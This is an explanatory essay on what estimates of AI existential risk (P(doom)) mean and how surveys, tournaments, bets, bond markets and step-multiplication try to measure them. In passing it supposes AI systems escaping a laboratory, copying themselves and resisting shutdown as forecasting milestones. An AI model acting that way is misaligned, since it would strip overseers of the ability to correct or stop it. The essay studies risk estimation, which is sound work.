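Greaves worries that there are many levels of description above basic physics, including biology, psychology and the social sciences. If we describe the missile crisis as a confrontation between two nuclear powers, the chance of war might be one in three. If we add what Kennedy and Khrushchev privately intended, it might be one in fifty, and if we keep adding detail, we may end up back at 0 or 1. She allows that one level might be the right one, or that a chance might be relative to a level. But she finds this complication unhelpful and leans towards evidential probabilities instead.

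The same problem affects AI. If we describe the situation only as several companies racing to build superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe by 2036 might be 10%. If we also specify whether their alignment methods will work, it might be 1% or 90%. So a researcher can say 10% without thinking that anything in the world has a 10% chance. She may think that the methods either work or don't, and be unsure which.

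### What the evidence supports

Bostrom thinks the most relevant sense of probability is roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. This is evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. He compares existential risk to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters to your decision, even if it is empty.

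On this reading, Hubinger can be wrong. If the evidence supports a probability of only 2%, he has misjudged it, even if an AI kills everyone the next day. But the probability depends on whose evidence is used. What he has seen inside Anthropic may support a different figure from what the public has seen, so he and a careful outsider could give different numbers and both be right.

Greaves thinks there is a fact about what the evidence supports, although our limitations may make it hard to work out. We can work it out for a die, but the evidence about AI includes experiments on current models, arguments about future ones, the history of technology and the behaviour of governments, and nobody has a formula for combining them.

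The evidence may not support a single probability. The uniqueness hypothesis in philosophy says that it always does, so if two people with the same evidence arrive at 1% and 20%, at least one of them has made a mistake. If the hypothesis is false, both may be reasonable. In that case, "the probability is at least 10%" is true on one permissible view of the evidence and false on another. Greaves acknowledges that claims that depend on evidential probability may be partly indeterminate for this reason. Some people respond by giving a range of probabilities.

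Even complete ignorance doesn't obviously imply a particular probability. Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. This follows if we give equal weight to "it can" and "it can't". But if we give equal weight to "it can't", "it can, but only if somebody orders it to" and "it can by itself", the probability that it can destroy the world becomes two-thirds, even though we have learned nothing new about AI. Alexander doesn't rely on the 50%, since his point is that we do know a good deal, but anyone weighing that evidence still has to decide how to divide up the possibilities it leaves open.

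### Betting on the end of the world

If "10%" is a credence, Hubinger's statement is true as long as he is that confident. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed to give such claims more substance by defining a person's credence by the odds they consider fair, like the spectator's 4 to 1 against team A.

This definition also explains why credences should follow the rules of probability. If you would pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, somebody can sell you both for £1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out, so you will lose 20p whether or not it rains.

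Betting can work for some very large claims about AI. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US real GDP per head will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side breaks even at a credence of 60/300, or 20%. Even this figure is inexact, because an extra dollar would presumably matter less to the winners after such a boom.

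The method fails for extinction. A ticket that pays £1 if humanity is extinct by 2036 is worthless to everybody, even someone certain it will win. A ticket that pays £1 in 2036 if humanity survives doesn't help either. It could be compared with an ordinary savings bond that pays £1 on the same date, but in the futures where the ticket pays nothing, nobody is around to collect on the bond. An optimist and a pessimist would therefore each value the ticket and the bond equally, so the comparison shows nothing about either person's credence.

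Someone who expects the world to end soon should prefer money now to money later more strongly than other people do. Caplan (2017), an economist who thinks Yudkowsky's fears are fanciful, used this difference in a bet with him that January. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The full terms, which Caplan reprinted in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, leave little to argue about. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date. He also wins if somebody who wants to end the world uses an obedient AI to do it.

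Let q be Yudkowsky's credence that he won't have to pay because AI has ended the world, and let r be the yearly rate at which he discounts later money for reasons other than doom. Over 13 years, he breaks even when

100 = (1 − q) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

With no discounting, q is 50%. At 3% a year, the $200 is worth about $136 today, so q is about 27%. At 5.5%, it is worth almost exactly $100, so q is about zero. Caplan wrote that he thought of the bet primarily as one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting.

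So we can't infer from the bet that Yudkowsky's credence is above 27% unless we know how he values money over time and where else he could borrow. If a bank would lend him $100 at 3% above inflation, he would owe it about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and the bank, like Caplan, couldn't collect if the world had ended. The loan would then be the better deal at any credence. He may also not have been interested in the money at all. The bet's terms required Caplan to say in his announcement that Yudkowsky didn't want the world destroyed and was trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to prevent it.

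A shorter bet makes interest less of a problem. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan pays Greg Colbourn $250 and receives $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date. Over four years, slightly longer than the bet lasts, the break-even credence is about 44% at 3% annual interest, and it would fall to zero only at a rate of about 19%.

Caplan adds that he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. That is a reasonable challenge to someone whose P(doom) for the next few years is 99%, but a weak one to someone at 10%, because the possibility of doom reduces their expected repayment on a ten-year loan by at most a tenth.

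### Reading doom from interest rates

If doom makes later money less valuable, people who expect it should save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates across the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose to use this to learn what investors believe. In the simplest version of their argument, the real interest rate r follows a rule named after the same Frank Ramsey:

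r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, including the risk that they won't live to see it, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to move spending from one time to another. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the interest rate would be 31%.

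The risk of doom affects the interest rate through ρ. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, so it would raise the interest rate from 2% to about 3%. An increase in growth from 1% to 2% a year would do the same. For the risk of doom to raise the rate to 31%, doom would have to be close to certain.

In the post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or the market was badly wrong, but we can't determine which from interest rates alone.

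Bond prices also can't be used to tell doom from its opposite. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares doom with "bliss", in which AI ends scarcity and everyone can have whatever they want. An extra dollar is useless after either, so both have the same effect on the price of a bond. If investors came to think bliss much more likely and doom less likely by the same amount, bond prices wouldn't move.

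The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* examines yields on US government bonds around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and the declines were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news for AI progress. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (doom or bliss) by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe for every release, because thirty such falls add up to nearly 3 percentage points a year. Unless other news kept pushing the probability back up, investors must have started with a probability of doom or bliss of about 25% or more per decade.

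Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, but say they can't tell from their data which is right. AI might make the government's finances, and so its bonds, look safer. Or the gains from AI might go to people who own shares, leaving people who rely on safe bonds with less to look forward to and more reason to save. Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model of something similar. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Interest rates also respond to things unrelated to AI. For example, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) mention the argument by Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing rates down.

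Even if economists solved all these problems, they would be measuring investors' credences, and investors also have no past cases of superintelligence on which to base them.

### Is an untestable credence meaningless?

Cosmos Institute makes the more basic objection that no outcome could show a P(doom) estimate to be wrong. An estimate of 30% is consistent both with AI turning out well and with AI killing everyone. Parish records would have exposed the error if Graunt had doubled his estimate, and hospital data would have exposed it if an epidemiologist had put the death rate from COVID-19 at ten times its true value. P(doom) only has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs, so Cosmos Institute concludes that it contains no information about the world.

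Applied to a single forecast, this test would exclude far too much. If a forecaster says that a president has a 17% probability of being impeached, neither outcome will show that the 17% was wrong. The same is true of a 50% probability of heads on the next coin toss. A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 1, so Andreessen's 0% would be one of only two values for P(doom) that pass the test, even though nobody would survive to see it refuted.

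Cosmos Institute answers that the 17% is useful because the forecaster also gives hundreds of other events a 17% chance, and roughly 17% of them happen. Those outcomes test how well the forecaster assigns probabilities in general, but there are no comparable cases for testing this on human extinction.

Alexander starts from the same forecasters and draws the opposite conclusion. He describes Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record. When the team says 17%, an oil trader who uses that number will do better over time than one who uses a random number. The team also revises its figure sensibly as news comes in. If somebody insists that such a number still isn't a real probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability", as long as people use it as they would a probability.

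That is a good defence of single-event probabilities in general, but it relies mostly on questions whose answers forecasters can later check. Forecasters who are accurate on those questions may not be accurate about extinction. Cosmos Institute also objects to the change of name. It argues that the number is either a rough heuristic, which nobody should put into an expected-value calculation, or a serious input to policy, which should meet the standards for one. But an engineer can use a rough figure in a calculation if she checks whether a different figure would change her decision.

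The charge also underestimates what consistency requires over time. Suppose a researcher's P(doom) for 2036 is 10%. She thinks there is a 25% probability that by 2030 some AI will escape from a laboratory and resist attempts to shut it down, and that this would raise her P(doom) to 28%. Her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, so if 2030 comes without such an escape, she has to go down to 4%:

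0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 4% = 10%

If nothing happens and she still says 10%, she has broken her own rule or needs to explain what other news kept the figure up. Other people can also score her 25% as an ordinary forecast, along with the rest of her record. Cosmos Institute's criticism is fair for a P(doom) that would stay the same whatever happened before the catastrophe, but a P(doom) that comes with commitments like these gives indirect information about the world.

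Consistency still doesn't determine which probability to start from. Another researcher could start at 0.1%, respond to the same events just as carefully and never come near 10%. Without enough shared evidence, their disagreement may last until 2036. Cosmos Institute is right about that, but it makes P(doom) hard to justify rather than meaningless.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction, and they largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They object to governments acting on such a probability without justifying it. Somebody who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can decline the bet. But when a government restricts AI because a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the restrictions also burden people who never accepted that estimate, and those people are entitled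 to ask where it came from.

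## Whether surveys and forecasting tournaments measure the risk

To explain a 10% estimate, a government could say that it came from more than one person. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely a catastrophe is. They have rewarded some participants for persuading one another, and have recently asked AI systems similar questions.

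Surveys and forecasting tournaments tell us what their participants think, but they may not measure the risk. Thermometers of different makes show nearly the same temperature in the same bath, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot the water is, and anyone can check a thermometer by putting it in boiling water. For a survey or tournament to measure the risk in a similar sense, different groups and methods should arrive at similar figures, a change of wording should make little difference, and there should be some way to check the forecasters' accuracy.

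### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. They discussed their forecasts in four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made others more accurate.

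The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion, which suggests that they didn't disagree simply because one group had overlooked something.

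People within each group also disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave figures too small to tell from zero on the published graph. The range is even wider for nearer dates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows that AI experts' answers for roughly the next five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. When answers differ this much, the median depends heavily on whom the organisers invite.

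### What divided the sceptics from the concerned

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median probability of 0.10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were experts who began with a median of 25%. They had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

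The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI will by then outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They disagreed about what would happen next, including how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

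The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The two groups argued for eight weeks without settling which reference class was right. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would close the gap by an expected 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%. By the participants' own estimates, most of their disagreement will remain after 2030.

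The two groups came much closer on a broader question, which was how likely AI is to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned 40%. The concerned put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the millennium. Their estimates of the risk this century, which is what most people want to know when they ask for a P(doom), therefore still differ by a factor of more than 150.

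The gap is large partly because the organisers recruited from the two ends of the debate. The participants' failure to converge is harder to explain away, because they were capable and well informed, spent weeks on the question, and had almost the same evidence.

### Surveys and panels since then

Surveys of AI researchers include more people than forecasting tournaments do, but require less work from each participant. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence, if built, will turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people who answer such surveys may differ from those who ignore them. They add that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, which gives them reason to think the change could be terrible.

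*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. We can't convert that result into a probability. One researcher might want a halt because of a 1% risk of extinction, while another might think the risk is 20% but oppose a halt because he expects it to fail.

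The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that questions experts repeatedly over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. So a politician who consults only one expert, even a candid one, will miss about half of the uncertainty. Narayanan advises the panel and thinks it is extremely valuable for forecasting AI's progress. But he and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of existential risk are no more rigorous than they were in 2024.

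In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians under two assumptions. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the medians are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. The last figure isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's and Ord's similar estimates, because it covers a different period, assumes very fast progress, and includes disasters that would leave more than seven billion people alive.

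Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

Different definitions can also make estimates look further apart than they are. To show how widely forecasts vary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares Dario Amodei's 25% with the 2% its own panel gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050. It describes the 25% as the chance of human extinction, but Amodei's estimate covered a broader range of outcomes.

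A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced much higher forecasts than the panel, but it also set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The MIT study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while the panel's question required more than 800 million deaths. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three anonymous rounds, reading one another's reasons between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, whereas the panel gave 0.3%. The same article says that the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the AI experts' figure, and the article omits the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%.

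The newest forecasters are AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a group of leading AI models that make new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, then submits a probability with a short explanation. Harford reports that in September the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

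| Exercise | Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Concerned experts | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
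| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO, 2026 | AI models | AI kills over 10% of people | 2050 | under 5% |

The last two rows are close, and the AI models' forecasts deserve some attention. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to other kinds of question. But the models learned from what people have written, and they can look up human forecasts before making their own, so their agreement with humans is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

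### Percentages and odds

In the tournament, people's answers depended greatly on how the organisers asked. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. It then asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them the odds of various events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and having them complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, as titotal recounts.

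For AI, the estimated chance of extinction falls from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first estimate implies 166 million expected deaths and the second about 277.

Titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations after a roulette wheel landed on a high number. The "1 in X" format may lower estimates by reminding people of lotteries, while percentages may raise them, since the ones we see in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100.

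*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests another reason. People generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", so someone expressing the same low level of worry may choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. That would make answers given in odds lower, as observed, but hardly by a factor of 600,000.

The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. Researchers could find out by showing one group the lightning risk as 0.0003% and asking for percentages, and showing another group only everyday odds, such as those for a roll of a die. At least one set of answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds, but we don't know that the lower answers are better, because examples of very rare events can lower an estimate just as percentages can keep it high.

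Percentages above 1% may often come from habit. Titotal imagines asking a friend who knows little about volcanoes how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend thinks that 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, so he says 5%, which is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites many experiments in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. This is partly because there is little room to guess too low when the probability is small. If the right answer is 0.1%, a guess can be too low by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but too high by almost a hundred points.

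The drastic result comes from members of the public, most of whom had probably never tried to put a number on extinction. Experts with settled opinions would presumably change their estimates much less. But even a tenfold drop would take the AI experts' median from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Professionals can also make mistakes with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the expert panel after readers noticed that it had presented one result incorrectly, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked for a prediction of other people's judgements, not for the probability of the outcome itself.

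### Checking the short-term forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the superforecasters and the experts almost equally accurate, and both far more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to always predict no change and to always predict that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

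The success of the no-change rule makes it harder to learn about doom from such a record. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, so a forecaster could do well by assuming that nothing dramatic would. Someone who applied that rule to human extinction would forecast 0% every year and have a perfect record until extinction happened, when nobody would be left to record the error.

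Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four results and multiply the ratios together, we get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That overstates their lead, because all four results depended on AI improving quickly, and anyone who expected that would have done well on every question.

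Experts were too optimistic about green technology, often by more than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. So we can't assume that the experts' 3% is more reliable than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Faster progress in AI also doesn't settle the dispute over its danger, because the sceptics of 2023 already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100.

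The Institute looked for a link between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk and found none, so we can't use their accuracy so far to decide whose P(doom) to believe. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, and a link may appear then.

The tournament's designers had foreseen much of this. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome.

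### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we could not identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, even if we could check thousands of forecasts. If they are right, an excellent track record would not support a forecaster's 1% estimate of existential risk, because the record would look the same if the true figure were one in a million.

Their argument depends on how people mark forecasts. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best mark by stating her true credence. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If her credence is q and she says p, the score she expects is

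q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p = q, so she gets the best expected score by being honest. But near zero, honesty improves her score very little. If the right probability is 0.1% and she says 1%, her expected score is worse by only 0.009², or about 0.00008.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can offset that.

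In the thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

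Their footnote derives these numbers. G's lower limit is ε (epsilon), here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events have true probabilities below ε, and on those G loses about ε per event by the logarithmic score, or ε² by the Brier score. Averaged over all events, he loses about ε² or ε³. Luck also makes each forecaster's scores vary from event to event, with a variance of about 0.1, so after N events the average score is typically off by √(0.1/N). For G's loss to be distinguishable from luck, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² with the Brier score.

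The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. One of them may get more predictable questions, and the resulting difference in scores hides G's tiny loss. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G then give identical forecasts and get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison.

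With shared questions and the logarithmic score, F's average lead works out at ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question, and the standard deviation of that lead is about ε/2, or 0.005. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 times its standard deviation, so

N = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

The same calculation with the Brier score gives about 81,000 questions. If every question has a true probability below 1%, none is wasted, and F needs only about 1,100 by the logarithmic score or 800 by the Brier score.

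These figures assume that luck follows a bell curve, which is reasonable only if some of the rare events happen. With a handful of questions, probably none would happen, and F would be ahead because he gave the lower probabilities. Someone who answered one in a trillion to every question would be even further ahead. With 1,100 questions and an average probability of 0.5%, five or six events should occur, enough for the scores to distinguish F from that person.

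Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call forecasters' tendency to overestimate rare events "simply empirically undetectable". A tournament with about a thousand questions about rare events could detect it. People would find that many questions exhausting, but AI models could answer them all in an afternoon.

Such a tournament still wouldn't tell us whether a P(doom) of 1% is too high. The events would have to be largely independent, and somebody would have to wait for the results. Showing that a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% is overestimating the risks would take about 108,000 questions, even if all the true probabilities were below that. Above all, none of the questions could be about human extinction. Accurate forecasts of dam failures and bridge collapses would show that a forecaster can handle small probabilities, but not that she knows how a superintelligence would behave.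 The 2022 tournament, with 38 questions answered so far, is a long way from testing even the ability to handle small probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of doom upwards. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10%. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximises her expected score by saying about 5%, the average, though she might feel that a figure like 0.3%, nearer the middle of her range in orders of magnitude, better describes her view. But if she gives the two figures equal weight, 5% is her credence, and the rule is working as it should. Their worry is more convincing when she has no clear weights and chooses a high figure to be safe.

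### Scoring people against one another

Organizers can't wait until 2100 to reward forecasters, and no one would be alive to receive a reward for correctly predicting extinction. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, which rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. In an earlier test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

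When forecasters are scored on how well they predict what other careful people will say, the hope is that their best guess will be the answer they reach by thinking carefully about the question. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Forecasters now have an easier way, because the tournament's medians are public. A forecaster who believes 10% but expects everybody else to repeat the published 3% will score best by answering 3% too.

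The next tournament might therefore show much more agreement than the first even if no one had learned anything. Agreement between groups is good evidence of measurement only if the groups reached their answers separately.

### Other methods, and multiplying the steps

Opinion isn't the only source of estimates. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. No method did well on everything, but three did best overall: adapting large scientific models, such as those used for the climate; Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects and give each link a conditional probability; and structured discussion among experts. All three are hard to use. Ordinary opinion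 surveys got a medium rating for rigour and low ratings for usefulness and treatment of uncertainty. These ratings are informal judgements too, but the review also made the factual finding that every source on AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

Estimates based on models and data can also disagree widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. Titotal extended a trend in the death tolls of over 13,000 terrorist attacks to cover the death of everyone on Earth, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. He advises against taking the number seriously. The trend covers three orders of magnitude and he had to extend it by seven more, so a very slight bend could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

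For AI, the usual alternative to a single guess is to split doom into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2022 with a series of premises that together imply an existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the approach around and list four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult.
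- Humanity bans it.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Doom happens only if all four safeguards fail. Its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working gets a P(doom) of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. The pessimist at 10% therefore thinks doom 6,561 times as likely as the optimist at 90% does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to survival, which the optimist thinks only about three times as likely, at 99.99% against 34%.

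"AI Survival Stories" concludes that P(doom) is probably at least 5%. If there is a 20% chance that people will build extremely powerful AI, then P(doom) is below 5% only if there is more than a 75% chance that the AI's goals or our oversight would save us. This calculation is useful because it shows how much confidence a low estimate requires. But the 5% covers the next few thousand years and includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, so it is compatible with a much lower risk by 2036.

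Multiplying can also mislead, because the list of steps partly determines the answer before anyone estimates a probability. Suppose there are four safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent doom, the chance of doom is 6.25%. If survival requires all four, it is 93.75%. We can't determine from the arithmetic whether one safeguard is enough or all are necessary. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study saw survival as needing many things to go right.

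The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver split the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to just under 2%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance of surviving the second should go up.

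The same mistake makes a big difference to P(doom). Take somebody who can't decide between the optimist, who gives each safeguard 90%, and the pessimist, who gives each 10%. She thinks each is equally likely to be right, so she gives the first safeguard a 50% chance. If she uses 50% for all four, she gets 6.25%. But if the first safeguard fails, that is evidence for the pessimist, and she should expect the others to fail as well. Her P(doom) should be the average of the two people's final answers:

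0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 65.61% ≈ 33%

Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance of each failure given the earlier ones, so their formula allows for this. But it is hard to remember to raise the later numbers, in this case from 50% to 82% for the second failure, and higher still for the third and fourth.

Another problem, which Beard and colleagues point out, is that combining several people's estimates at each step can give a different result from combining their final estimates. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and the chance that it kills everyone if it is built. The first says 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 80% for both. Multiplying each expert's two answers puts doom at 9%, 9% and 64%, with a median of 9%. But the median answer to each separate question is 80%, and multiplying those medians gives 64%. A report could truthfully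 say that the median expert puts doom at 9%, or that the experts' median estimates imply 64%.

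## Ranges, belief and plausibility in place of one number

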